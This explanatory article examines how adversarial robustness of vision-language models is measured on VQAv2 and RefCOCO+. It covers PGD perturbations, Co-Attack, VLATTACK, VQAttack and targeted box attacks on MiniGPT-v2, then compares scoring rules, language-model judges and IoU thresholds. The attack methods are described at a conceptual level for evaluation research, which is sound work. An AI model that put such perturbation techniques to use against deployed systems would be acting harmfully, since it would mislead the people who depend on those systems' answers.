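# Measuring the adversarial robustness of visual question answering and visual grounding

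## Visual question answering, visual grounding and adversarial perturbations

Visual question answering is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. Visual grounding is the task of finding the part of an image that a phrase describes. Both tasks use vision-language models, which take pixels and words together as input. To measure a model's adversarial robustness, researchers make small, deliberate changes to the pixels or words and count how often the model then fails. Much of this work uses two public datasets, VQAv2 for questions and RefCOCO+ for phrases.

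A photograph shows three giraffes, one with its head lowered. In visual question answering, the question might be "How many giraffes are there?", and the model should answer "3". In visual grounding, the model receives a referring expression, a phrase that singles out one object, such as "giraffe with lowered head". It should return four numbers that define a box around that giraffe. The photograph comes from COCO, a large Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, which both datasets use. An answer earns credit according to how many of ten people gave it, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough.

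### VQAv2

The first VQA dataset, from 2015, contained 614,000 questions about COCO photographs, and a model could answer many of them without using the image. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy. This was partly because people looked at the image while writing the question, so they asked about clock towers when the image contained one.

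VQAv2 repairs the original dataset by adding a second image for each question. A crowd worker saw 24 images that resembled the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The giraffe photograph, for example, might be paired with a photograph of two giraffes. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. A model that reads only the question gives the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong.

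The pairing is incomplete because workers found no suitable partner image for 22% of the questions (images of bananas that are not yellow, for example, are hard to find), and for about 9% the most common answer for the new image was the same as for the original. Balancing the data still made guessing less successful. MCB, the model that won the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 60.36% on the old data and 54.22% on the balanced data after the same training. A model given no image fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and recovered only to 43.01% when Goyal and colleagues trained it on the full balanced set.

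That 43% matters for attacks because changing the image cannot change the answer of a model that ignores it. Some of the apparent robustness to image changes on VQAv2 may therefore come from answers that the model would have given without the image.

According to the VQA project's home page, the dataset has 204,721 images and 1,105,904 questions, each with ten human answers. Each annotated question also has an answer type, which the project's download page lists as "yes/no", "number" or "other". The giraffe question is a "number" question. The organisers of the VQA (2017) challenge released the answers to the training and validation questions, so people who attack models on VQAv2 tend to use validation questions.

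### RefCOCO+

*Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (Yu, Poirson and colleagues, 2016) describes the two-player game that produced RefCOCO+. The first player saw an image with one object outlined and wrote an expression for that object. The second player saw the expression and the image without the outline, and clicked on the object they thought it described. If the click was correct, the players earned points and swapped roles.

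In RefCOCO, players could use any words they liked, and they described the giraffe as "giraffe on left". RefCOCO+ banned location words, so players had to describe appearance instead, as in "giraffe with lowered head". *Latent Expression Generation for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2025) describes RefCOCO+ as harder than RefCOCO for this reason.

Yu and colleagues chose only images with at least two objects of the same category, and the average image has 3.9 of them, so an attacker can nearly always find a plausible wrong box. The expressions average only 3.53 words, so an attacker who changes a single word can be changing more than a quarter of the text.

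The dataset has 141,564 expressions for 49,856 objects in 19,992 images. Its test set comes in two parts, testA, whose targets are people, and testB, whose targets are everything else. The sizes of the parts appear in *Grounding Referring Expressions in Images by Variational Context* (2017), and stand here beside those of VQAv2:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, questions | 443,757 | 214,354 | 447,793 |
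| RefCOCO+, expressions | 120,191 | 10,758 | 5,726 (testA) and 4,889 (testB) |

These are counts of expressions, and there are far fewer distinct targets. *Resilience through Scene Context in Visual Referring Expression Generation* (2024) gives about 1,900 items for testA and 1,800 for testB, or roughly three expressions per object. Three successes on testA may therefore come from three descriptions of the same person in one photograph, which is weaker evidence than three separate cases.

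RefCOCO+ and VQAv2 both use photographs from COCO, but those in RefCOCO+ come from COCO's training split, while the VQAv2 validation questions are about images in its validation split. Attacks on the VQAv2 validation questions and on RefCOCO+ testA therefore share no photographs.

### How an attacker finds a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image or text, chosen to make a model fail. A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. For images, the perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any one of these values may change. With a budget of 4/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124. The budget is written as a fraction because models usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. It doesn't limit how many values may change, so an attacker may alter every pixel.

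Perturbed inputs differ from questions that people write to fool a question-answering model, such as those in the AdVQA dataset. A failure on AdVQA shows that the model cannot handle a genuine question about an unaltered photograph, but it does not show whether a tiny change to the input would make the model fail on a question it normally answers correctly.

Random noise within a budget of 4/255 seldom does much harm, so the attacker has to search. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for image classifiers. It goes like this:

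1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right one.
3. Work out, for each pixel value, whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss, and move every value one small step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and return to step 2.

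In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, xᵗ the image after t rounds, y the right output, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the answer to step 3 for all pixel values at once, and sgn keeps only its direction, up or down. α is the step size, 𝒮 is the set of changes that the budget allows, and Π is the operation that pulls back changes in step 4. Suppose α is 1/255, the budget is 4/255 and the harmful direction for a pixel value of 120 stays "up". The value rises to 124 over four rounds and stays there, because 125 would exceed the budget. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full size ε.

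Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses lay close together, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They did not rule out rare, much worse perturbations that PGD misses. Their evidence also comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, so the conjecture is only a reasonable guess for models that output answers or boxes.

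Attacks differ in their goal and in what the attacker knows. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, such as any answer but "3" or any box that misses the giraffe with the lowered head. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives an output the attacker chose beforehand, such as the answer "7" or a box in the top left corner. A white-box attack uses full access to the victim model's weights, which PGD needs to compute the gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another.

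### From the first attacks to Co-Attack

In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), Xu, Chen and colleagues described an early targeted, white-box attack on visual question answering. They attacked MCB and N2NMN, two models of the time, using the original VQA dataset rather than VQAv2. N2NMN assembles a different network for each question. They combined 6,000 pairs of questions and target answers with five source images, for 30,000 cases, and obtained the target answer in about 94 to 96% of them on both models.

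The success rate depends heavily on which answers the attacker targets. All of the target answers in that experiment came from the dataset and so fitted their questions. When Xu and colleagues paired questions with answers of the wrong kind, such as a number for a question about colour, success fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. In another test, they tried ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 images each. Nine pairs worked on every image, and the tenth worked on none. They attribute this to the models having learned which answers go with which questions, whatever the picture shows. Their 94% is also not directly comparable with results for a budget such as 4/255, because they capped the root-mean-square size of the perturbation at 20 but set no cap on individual pixels.

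For some years afterwards, researchers changed either the image or the text, mostly with attack methods borrowed from image classification or language processing. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) changed both together. They attacked a newer kind of model, which learns from large collections of images and captions before it is trained for a particular task.

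Image and text perturbations computed separately can pull the model in opposite directions and partly cancel. To address this, Co-Attack first replaces a word in the text, then runs a PGD-like search on the image with the altered text in place. The search pushes the model's internal representation of the image-text pair away from its original position.

Co-Attack improved on simpler attacks, but unevenly. On visual entailment, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from an image, it succeeded on 79.27% of inputs to the ALBEF model, against 70.57% for separately computed changes. An attack on the image alone, aimed directly at the model's final prediction, reached 77.30%. On RefCOCO+, Zhang and colleagues give success rates only for the simpler attacks and illustrate Co-Attack with heat maps. Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023) later reported success rates for Co-Attack on RefCOCO+ in *VLATTACK*,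 where they ran it on other models to compare it with their own method.

VLATTACK is a transfer attack. Yin and colleagues compute image changes on a publicly released model and try them on versions of it fine-tuned for a particular task. If the altered image fails, they try replacing a word in the text. In one example, replacing "kid" with "child" had no effect, but replacing "small" with "cute" changed the model's output. If that fails too, they combine image and word changes.

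### The models under attack

The oldest models that still appear in this literature are fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further for one task, and they answer questions by choosing from a fixed list. ViLT (2021) cuts the image into patches and feeds the patches and words into a single Transformer, the network design also used in large language models. Its last layer scores every answer in the list and the model outputs the one with the highest score, so a successful attack can only change the answer to another one in the list.

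ALBEF, also from 2021, processes image and text separately before merging them. For grounding, it ranks boxes proposed by a detector, using a heat map of the image regions that most influence its decision. An attack on ALBEF's grounding therefore has to change the ranking. If the proposals are unchanged, the wrong box will still fit closely around some object.

UniTAB and OFA, both from 2022, generate their output one token at a time, as a language model does. A token may be a piece of a word or a coordinate, and four coordinate tokens define a box, so the same network can answer "3" or draw a box around a giraffe. Its boxes can also be wrong in ways that ALBEF's cannot. Yin and colleagues show attacks that stretch and deform the original box instead of moving it to another object.

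Multimodal large language models, such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2 (both 2023), connect an image encoder to the kind of language model used in chatbots. MiniGPT-v2 writes box coordinates as ordinary text, so an attacker can target them like any other output. In *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this by making the text of the correct box less probable, using full access to the weights. A second attack, which ignored the phrase to be located and pushed the encoder's representation of the image as far as possible from the original, did more damage.

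Most published attack results on RefCOCO+ are for older designs. Zhang and colleagues attacked ALBEF, and Yin and colleagues attacked UniTAB and OFA. Gao and colleagues attacked a newer design, the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-v2, but that model is itself three years old in 2026. These results therefore do not show how a current model would score under the same attacks.

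## When an answer counts as wrong on VQAv2

Ten people looked at a photograph of a pole with a light on top and answered a question about what was on the pole. Six wrote "light", three wrote "streetlight" and one wrote "lamp". A model answers the same question with "light" before an attack and "streetlight" after it. Some published rules count this as a successful attack and others don't, so two papers can report very different success rates for the same set of answers.

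### The VQA score

In the simplest form of the VQA score, the official accuracy measure for VQAv2, an answer that n of the ten people gave earns

$$\min\left(\frac{n}{3},\,1\right)$$

The official score applies the formula ten times, leaving out a different one of the ten people's answers each time, and averages the results. The organisers of the VQA challenge chose this to make model scores comparable with human scores, since they can only compare a person's answer with those of the other nine.

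Three people gave "streetlight". In three of the ten rounds, one of those three people is left out, so two matches remain and the round yields 2/3. In the other seven rounds, all three matches remain and the round yields 1. The average is (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1)/10 = 0.9. For "lamp", one round yields 0 and nine yield 1/3, which averages to 0.3. "Light" scores 1, and an answer that nobody gave, such as "hydrant", scores 0. The only other possible score is 0.6, for an answer that two people gave. A script that skips the averaging would give "streetlight" full credit.

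An answer scores 1 if at least four people gave it, so two different answers can both earn full credit. If five people write "sofa" and five write "couch", either answer scores 1. The official script ignores capital letters, articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits, but it does not match synonyms. If nobody wrote "lamppost", that answer scores 0 even if it fits the picture well.

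### Rules for a successful attack

The loosest rule counts any changed answer as wrong. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces this rule to attacks on image classifiers, where an attack succeeds if it changes the output category. The rule works well there because categories seldom overlap in meaning, whereas answers to questions often do.

In VLATTACK, Yin and colleagues treat the answer with the highest VQA score as the only correct one and count any other answer as a successful attack. They attack only questions that the model first answered with this top label, so their rule gives the same results as counting every changed answer as a success. The two rules differ when a study includes other questions. If an attack changes "streetlight" to the top label, "light", only the changed-answer rule counts it as a success. If the model wrongly answers "hydrant"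 both before and after the attack, the top-label rule counts a success even though the attack did not cause the mistake. The top-label rule also needs a way to break ties, as in the sofa example.

*VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, makes the attacker's task harder by counting an attack as successful only if the new answer is outside the whole set of correct answers. It still selects questions by the stricter standard, using 6,000 on which every target model gave the top label, so the attacker has to move the model from the best answer to one that is not accepted at all. Success depends heavily on what qualifies an answer for the set. If one person giving an answer is enough, "lamp" is correct, although it earns only 0.3 under the VQA score.

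Researchers can also report the drop in average VQA score without judging each answer individually, or they can ask a language model whether the new answer is wrong. The table applies all five approaches to three possible answers. It assumes that the clean answer was "light" and that an answer is acceptable if at least one person gave it. The entries for the language model are guesses at the verdicts of a sensible judge.

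| Answer after the attack | VQA score | Answer changed | Not the top label | Not an accepted answer | Fall in VQA score | Language model asked if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "streetlight" | 0.9 | success | success | failure | 0.1 | probably failure |
| "lamp" | 0.3 | success | success | failure | 0.7 | probably failure |
| "hydrant" | 0 | success | success | success | 1.0 | success |

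If these three answers were the whole experiment, the attack success rate (ASR) would be 100% under the first two rules and 33% under the accepted-answers rule, and the average VQA score would fall from 100 to 40. "Lamp" is a reasonable description of the object, but it loses most of its credit because only one person used the word.

The published figures only partly show the lower success rates one would expect from the accepted-answers rule. Both papers by Yin and colleagues attack ViLT on VQAv2, using perturbations computed on its pre-trained version, and run the same six older attacks for comparison. Four of the six have lower success rates in VQAttack than in VLATTACK. FDA, for example, drops from 29.27% to 20.08%. The other two have higher rates. SSP, which attacks only the image, rises from 50.36% to 61.36%, and Co-Attack rises from 35.13% to 50.12%. A stricter rule cannot raise a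 success rate on the same answers, so the questions or the attack settings must account for those increases. Because the rules differ, the two papers' main figures for ViLT, 78.05% for VLATTACK and 79.00% for VQAttack, are less alike than they look.

### VQA score and success rate on the same answers

The F3 paper directly compares two of these measures. Zhang and colleagues were testing a defence, and they worried that readers would think their attacks weak because the drop in VQA score was smaller than the success rates of 80% or more that readers are used to seeing. So they calculated both figures for three attacks on InstructBLIP, a 2023 multimodal language model, using 1,000 VQAv2 questions.

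PGD took 20 steps and could change each pixel by at most 8/255. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) has no cap on individual pixels but penalises the overall size of the change. AutoAttack runs several different attacks, also limited to 8/255. The last column below is calculated from the reported figures.

| Attack | VQA score before | VQA score after | ASR (answer changed) | Share of the original score lost |
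|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.95 | 27.17 | 86.50% | 64% |
| C&W | 75.95 | 24.88 | 90.00% | 67% |
| AutoAttack | 75.95 | 15.66 | 99.50% | 79% |

The attacks rank in the same order on both measures, but the success rate is about 20 percentage points higher than the share of the score lost. AutoAttack changed all but five of the 1,000 answers, but the model still scored 15.66 points. The five unchanged answers account for at most half a point, so at least 15 points came from answers that changed and still earned credit. The same subtraction gives at least 13.7 points for PGD and 14.9 for C&W.

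Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to synonyms, with an example like the one above: for a pole with a sign on it, the VQA score accepts "light", "streetlight", "sign" and "light pole". Synonyms probably explain much of the gap, but some of the credit may come from questions that the model got wrong before the attack and right after it, since its original score was 24 points below the maximum. Suppose it had answered 85% of the yes/no questions correctly and the attack reversed every one of those answers. The 15% that were wrong would become right, and because yes/no questions make up 38.4% of the sample, this alone would add nearly 6 points. Such accidental corrections offset some of the damage in an average score, but a count of changed answers includes them as successes for the attacker.

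Zhang and colleagues attacked eight more models, with C&W or with AutoAttack at the larger budget of 16/255, and these also kept some credit, scoring from 13.33 to 22.66. A score of zero is therefore a poor benchmark for a completely successful attack on VQAv2. The figures are stable across samples. Under C&W, InstructBLIP scored 24.19 on 5,000 questions and 24.88 on 1,000.

### A human check on ViLT's answers

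People can recognise a synonym that a script misses. In the VLATTACK paper, Yin and colleagues randomly sampled 650 examples and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge the answers ViLT gave after the attack. Three workers saw each answer with the original image and question and chose "Definitely Correct", "Not Sure" or "Definitely Wrong", and the majority choice became the verdict. They did this for their own attack and for SSP, the strongest of the older attacks in their comparison on ViLT.

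| | SSP | VLATTACK |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely correct | 413 (64%) | 307 (47%) |
| Not sure | 58 (9%) | 56 (9%) |
| Definitely wrong | 179 (28%) | 287 (44%) |
| Automatic ASR | 50.36% | 78.05% |

VLATTACK still produces more wrong answers than SSP, 1.6 times as many according to the workers and 1.55 times as many according to the automatic count. For both attacks, however, the share of answers that the workers called definitely wrong is only a little over half the automatic success rate. The check confirms that VLATTACK beats SSP, as Yin and colleagues say, but it also suggests that the top-label rule counts many acceptable answers as failures of the model.

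The number of automatic successes that workers judged correct depends on where the 650 examples came from, which the paper doesn't say. If they were drawn at random from all the attacked questions, the automatic rule should count about 507 of the VLATTACK answers as successes and 143 as failures. Workers called 307 answers definitely correct, so even if those included all 143 failures, at least 164 were automatic successes, or about a third of the 507. If the examples came only from automatic successes, workers would confirm only 44% of them, which would reduce VLATTACK's success rate from 78.05% to about 34%. The same calculation gives about 14% for SSP.

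The paper also doesn't state whether both attacks used the same 650 questions, how often the workers agreed, or what happened when three workers chose three different options. VLATTACK may change a word of the question, but the workers saw only the original wording. If the new word altered the meaning, ViLT could have answered the altered question correctly and the workers would still have marked that answer wrong. SSP doesn't change the text, so this problem could only have favoured VLATTACK.

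### Language models as judges

ViLT's answers are short, so a script can compare them with the ten human answers. A chatbot may reply with a sentence such as "There appears to be an old-fashioned streetlight on the pole", which matches none of the ten. Researchers can tell the model to answer in one or two words, or have another language model judge its reply.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Attack*, did the latter for a targeted attack on 300 COCO photographs. Their questions do not come from VQAv2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked a prominent object in each image, chose something to replace it with, and wrote three questions about the object without naming it. After the attack, GPT-4o scored each reply by these rules:

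- 0 if the original object's name appears and the target's does not
- 1 if the target's name, or a closely related term, appears and the original's does not
- 0.5 in every other case, including replies that mention both or neither

Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer "hydrant" when the correct answer is "light". "Hydrant" scores 1 and "light" scores 0. "Lamp" contains neither word, so on a literal reading of the rules it scores 0.5 and counts as half a success, even though it is a correct answer. "A hydrant, not a light" also scores 0.5, even though the attack fully succeeded.

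Nie and colleagues report the average of these scores as the attack success rate, which makes it hard to tell how often the attack fully succeeded. V-Attack averages 0.560 on the questions across four models. That could mean full success on 56% of the questions and failure on the rest, or full success on 12% and a score of 0.5 on the others. Their figures for newer models, 0.405 for GPT-5 and 0.217 for Claude 4, could arise without any full successes. Reporting the shares of 0, 0.5 and 1 separately would show how often the attack fully succeeded.

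The same experiment suggests that half marks for replies that would be vague even without an attack have only a small effect on the scores. The weakest attack in the comparison, MF-it, averages only 0.031 on the questions, so ordinary vagueness can hardly add more than a few hundredths.

*Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scale to calculate success rates uniformly for models that write free text. A judge receives the original text, the attacker's target text and the model's output, reasons step by step, and gives a score. Output similar to the original scores 0, and output unrelated to either text scores 0.5. According to the prompt, output scores 1 if it is similar to the "actual generated text", which is presumably a mistake for the target text, since any output is similar to itself. In one example, the original caption describes a rooster in a field, the target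 describes a horse-drawn trolley full of people, and the attacked model's output describes a small bus on a street. The judge noted that the trolley and bus were both vehicles but gave 0.5 because the main objects differed.

These examples are captions, so the method would need some adjustment for VQAv2. The judge in Xie and colleagues' prompt is given only text. If a model correctly described a fence behind the rooster, the description would be unrelated to both texts, and the attack would receive half a mark. For a question with ten human answers, the judge's prompt should include at least all ten.

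Judges also make mistakes, and these shift the success rate in a predictable way. Let p be the true success rate, m the share of real successes that the judge misses, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successes. The measured rate is then

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

If both error rates are 5%, a true attack success rate of 10% appears as 14%, and a true rate of 90% appears as 86%. An attack that never works appears to succeed 5% of the time. These errors matter most for robust models, where false successes can outnumber real ones. They also shrink the measured gap between two attacks, here by a tenth.

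Researchers can estimate m and f by having people label a sample of the same replies, then correct the measured rate by subtracting f and dividing by 1 − m − f. The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often on every attack, which may be untrue. Vague answers are harder to judge than a change from "light" to "hydrant", for example. If the error rates differ enough between two attacks, the judge can rank them in the wrong order.

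### Yes/no questions

Yes/no questions behave so differently under attack that their results need to be reported separately. In the F3 comparison, 38.4% of the 1,000 questions were yes/no, 14.0% asked for a number, and 47.6% were classed as "other", but the reported success rates and scores pool all three types.

Synonyms barely matter for yes/no questions. A change from "yes" to "no" reverses the answer, so it is much stronger evidence of harm than a change from "light" to "streetlight". The exception is a question on which people disagreed. If six people said "yes" and four said "no", both answers have a VQA score of 1, so the attack doesn't lower the model's score. Under the accepted-answers rule, a reversal may count as a failed attack if even one person gave the new answer.

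Guessing also works far better on yes/no questions than on open questions, where a blind guess usually scores little. An attack that only stops the model from using the image may leave it guessing at random, which gets about half of the yes/no questions right. With the F3 mix of questions, a model that guessed on yes/no questions and scored nothing elsewhere would still have a VQA score of about 19.

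AutoAttack pushed InstructBLIP below that level, to 15.66. Even if every remaining point came from yes/no questions, the model would score at most 41% on them, below the 50% expected from guessing. AutoAttack must therefore have done more than hide the image, either by steering the model towards the wrong one of the two answers or by making it reply with something other than yes or no. PGD and C&W left scores above 19, so the pooled figures don't show whether those attacks steered the model or left it guessing.

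Pooling can also give two quite different attacks the same success rate. Suppose one attack changes 90% of yes/no answers and 40% of the rest, while another changes 40% of yes/no answers and 71% of the rest. On the F3 mix, both would have a success rate of 59%. The mix also varies between experiments. Models tend to answer yes/no questions more accurately, so a study that attacks only questions the model first answered correctly will usually have a higher share of them.

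## When a box counts as wrong on RefCOCO+

On VQAv2, a script compares the model's answer with ten human answers. On RefCOCO+, it compares the model's box with one true box, and the two almost never match to the pixel. The usual rule therefore accepts any box that overlaps the true one enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

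$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* counts a box as correct if its IoU is larger than 0.5, so a box at exactly 0.5 is wrong. Gao et al. and Yin et al. both kept this threshold for their attacks.

### Near misses and small objects

Suppose the true box is a square with sides of s pixels, and an attack moves the model's box sideways by d pixels without changing its size. The boxes share an area of s(s − d) and together cover s(s + d), so

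$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{s-d}{s+d}$$

If a predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways by d pixels, its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box of width s stays above 0.5 as long as d is less than a third of s. If every object in a test set were 100 pixels wide and the model located them all perfectly, an attack that shifted every box sideways by 33 pixels would leave accuracy at 100%, but a shift of 34 pixels would cut it to zero.

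A box 30 pixels wide fails after a shift of 10 pixels. Diagonal shifts lower IoU more, because they reduce the overlap in both width and height. *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (2021) gives figures that match diagonal shifts of one and four pixels. Between the shorter shift and the longer one, IoU falls from 0.53 to 0.06 for a 6-pixel box, but only from 0.90 to 0.65 for a 36-pixel box. *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) points out that the small box may look as good to a person as it did before.

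Boxes around small objects are therefore easier to make wrong if an attack moves all boxes by about the same number of pixels, but size makes no difference if it moves each box by the same fraction of its width. Equal pixel shifts seem more likely in models that write coordinates as digits. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked models of this kind, which find buttons and other elements on a screen. Positions run from 0 to 1,000, so adding one to the tens digit moves a coordinate by 1% of the screen's width. That is a fifth of the width of an element that spans 5% of the screen, but only a fiftieth of the width of one that spans half of it. Success rates broken down by object size would show which kind of shift occurs on RefCOCO+, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report them.

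### Stretched boxes, wrong objects and unreadable output

Stretched boxes, like those Yin and colleagues found, can count as wrong even when they surround the right object. A box centred on the right giraffe but twice the proper width has an IoU of 0.5, so it counts as wrong. A centred box that is 1.42 times the proper width and height also fails. A person could probably still tell which giraffe either box marks.

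When only one edge moves, it can move further before the box fails: inwards by half the box's width, or outwards by its full width. Yin and colleagues, however, thought that changing a single coordinate could greatly affect the result, so they limited their grounding attacks to a budget of 4/255, against 16/255 for their other tasks.

A box around a different giraffe usually has an IoU near 0, so it counts as wrong, just like the stretched box. But the rule can miss this error when animals stand close together. If the correct giraffe is 100 pixels wide and another of the same size is offset 30 pixels to the side, a perfect box around the wrong giraffe has an IoU of 0.54 with the correct box. The attack then counts as a failure even though the model picked the wrong animal.

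An older way of testing separates these errors. *Improving Referring Expression Grounding with Cross-modal Attention-guided Erasing* (2019) reports results in two settings. In one, the model chooses among the annotated boxes, so a mistake always means the wrong object. In the other, it chooses among boxes proposed by a detector, and the chosen box counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. The detector can miss the object before the model receives the phrase. In *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (2026), for example, the candidate boxes covered only 88.34% of the true boxes in the RefCOCO+ validation set. Choosing among annotated boxes avoids that problem, but it doesn't suit models that generate their own coordinates, and it can't detect stretching.

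A model that writes coordinates as text may write something that isn't a box, such as three numbers or a sentence. Ran and Zhao count such unreadable output as a success for an untargeted attack and a failure for a targeted one. This seems reasonable, since the user gets no usable location and the attacker doesn't get the chosen one. Unreadable output is a milder failure than a wrong box because software can detect it and query the model again. The choice hardly mattered in their experiments because only 5 of 13,164 outputs were unreadable in the untargeted tests and 1 of 6,280 in the targeted tests. Gao and colleagues don't say how often MiniGPT-v2 produced unreadable output.

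Sometimes the dataset itself is wrong. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (2024) shows that RefCOCO+ and related datasets contain phrases that fit several objects, inaccurately drawn boxes, and phrases that don't match their target. If a phrase fits two giraffes equally well, an attack that moves the model's box from one to the other counts as a success even though both boxes are right. Attacking only phrases that the model got right before the attack removes many of the mismatched labels, because the model will usually have been marked wrong on them already. It removes fewer of the ambiguous phrases, since the model may have picked the annotated giraffe by chance.

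### Mean IoU and stricter thresholds

Mean IoU, the average IoU over all test items, reveals near misses. In the imaginary test set above, shifting every box by 33 pixels leaves accuracy at 100% but lowers mean IoU from 1 to 0.50. Mean IoU gives every item the same weight regardless of object size, as *0.5%>100%* (2026) notes. That paper is about referring segmentation, in which the model marks the object's exact pixels (a mask) instead of drawing a box.

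Papers on segmentation often also report overall IoU, which divides the total intersection across the test set by the total union, so large objects dominate it. If a model perfectly boxes a giraffe 300 pixels on a side but places a bird's 30-pixel-square box where it doesn't overlap the bird's true box of the same size, overall IoU is 0.98 and mean IoU is 0.5. An attack that made a model miss every small object might therefore barely lower overall IoU.

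Mean IoU has its own blind spot. A value of 0.5 could mean that every box is half right, or that half are perfect and half are on the wrong object. Reporting accuracy at several thresholds separates these cases. *Meta Compositional Referring Expression Segmentation* (2023) does this for masks on RefCOCO+, at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. For the sideways shift, a box passes threshold t as long as

$$d < s\,\frac{1-t}{1+t}$$

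At a threshold of 0.9, a 100-pixel box fails after a shift of 6 pixels and a 30-pixel box after a shift of 2. Stricter thresholds therefore detect small shifts, but they also fail more boxes because of careless annotation, and they allow almost no error on small objects. A stretched box and a box on the wrong giraffe both fail at a strict threshold, but at 0.1 the stretched box passes, while a box around a giraffe standing well apart still fails. Accuracy at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 together would show roughly how many boxes had moved to another object and how many had only become less precise.

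### Any wrong box, a fixed box and swapped boxes

Gao and colleagues tested three goals for an attacker. The untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any box that fails the threshold. The fixed-box attack succeeds if the model returns the same box for every phrase, here one in the top left corner that covers 4% of the image. The swapped-box attack succeeds if the model returns the box of the next object in the image's list, with the last object matched to the first, so the phrase for one giraffe might return the box of another.

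All the attacks used white-box PGD on MiniGPT-v2, with 100 steps of size 1/255 and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Gao and colleagues tested them on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which has longer expressions.

The results below are averages over the eight validation and test sets of the three datasets. For the targeted attacks, a predicted box counts as a match if its IoU with the attacker's chosen box is above 0.5.

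| Goal and method | Share of boxes that match | No attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong box, by disturbing the image representation | the true box | 81.15% | 23.24% |
| Any wrong box, by making the correct text less probable | the true box | 81.15% | 38.90% |
| One fixed box | the top left corner | 0.13% | 61.84% |
| Swapped boxes | the next object's box | 8.89% | 30.14% |

The paper's text gives 33.90% for the attack on the correct text, but the eight published results average 38.90%, so 33.90% is probably a misprint. The 81.15% figure is also calculated from the published results.

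The fixed-box attack's 61.84% result needs little correction for chance. RefCOCO+ phrases rarely describe something that fills the top left corner, so MiniGPT-v2 almost never returned that box without an attack.

The swapped-box attack is different because its target is a real object that the model might choose by mistake. Even without an attack, the model's answers meet the attacker's goal for 8.89% of phrases, which is the base rate. So at least 21.25 percentage points of the attack's 30.14% success rate must be due to the attack, and the rest may not be.

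Gao and colleagues don't explain the base rate. Two likely causes are ordinary confusion between objects and overlapping boxes. The formula for choosing targets could also contribute, because in an image with only one listed object, the "next" object is the same one and the target is the correct box. With a clean accuracy of 81%, such images would account for the whole base rate if about 11% of phrases came from them.

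The differences between datasets point more towards confusion. The base rate averages 6.1% on RefCOCO and 10.9% on RefCOCO+, and the share of boxes that are wrong without an attack rises similarly, from 14.5% to 23.6%. Images with a single listed object would instead make the base rate higher on RefCOCO, because the model finds the correct box more often there and the two datasets have almost the same number of objects per image.

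Gao and colleagues suggest that swapping is harder because the targets vary in size and position, while the fixed box is always in the same place. They also count each phrase separately in their 30.14% figure. If an image has three objects and each swap independently has a 30% chance of success, all three succeed less than 3% of the time. The 30.14% is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker could rearrange a whole image.

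### Masks and clicks

Attack papers from 2025 and 2026 use several other rules, and some don't define a successful attack. *VEAttack* (2025) gives only a model's performance on RefCOCO+ before and after the attack. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports mean IoU before and after an attack on SAM3, a segmentation model. SAM3 is supposed to mark everything that matches a short phrase, such as all the giraffes for "giraffe", so choosing the wrong giraffe isn't a possible error.

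Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MBA*, attacked referring segmentation on RefCOCO+ to make the model mark nothing. They count an attack as successful when the model's mask has fewer than 30% as many pixels as the true mask. They ignore where those pixels are, so a full-sized mask on the wrong object counts as a failed attack.

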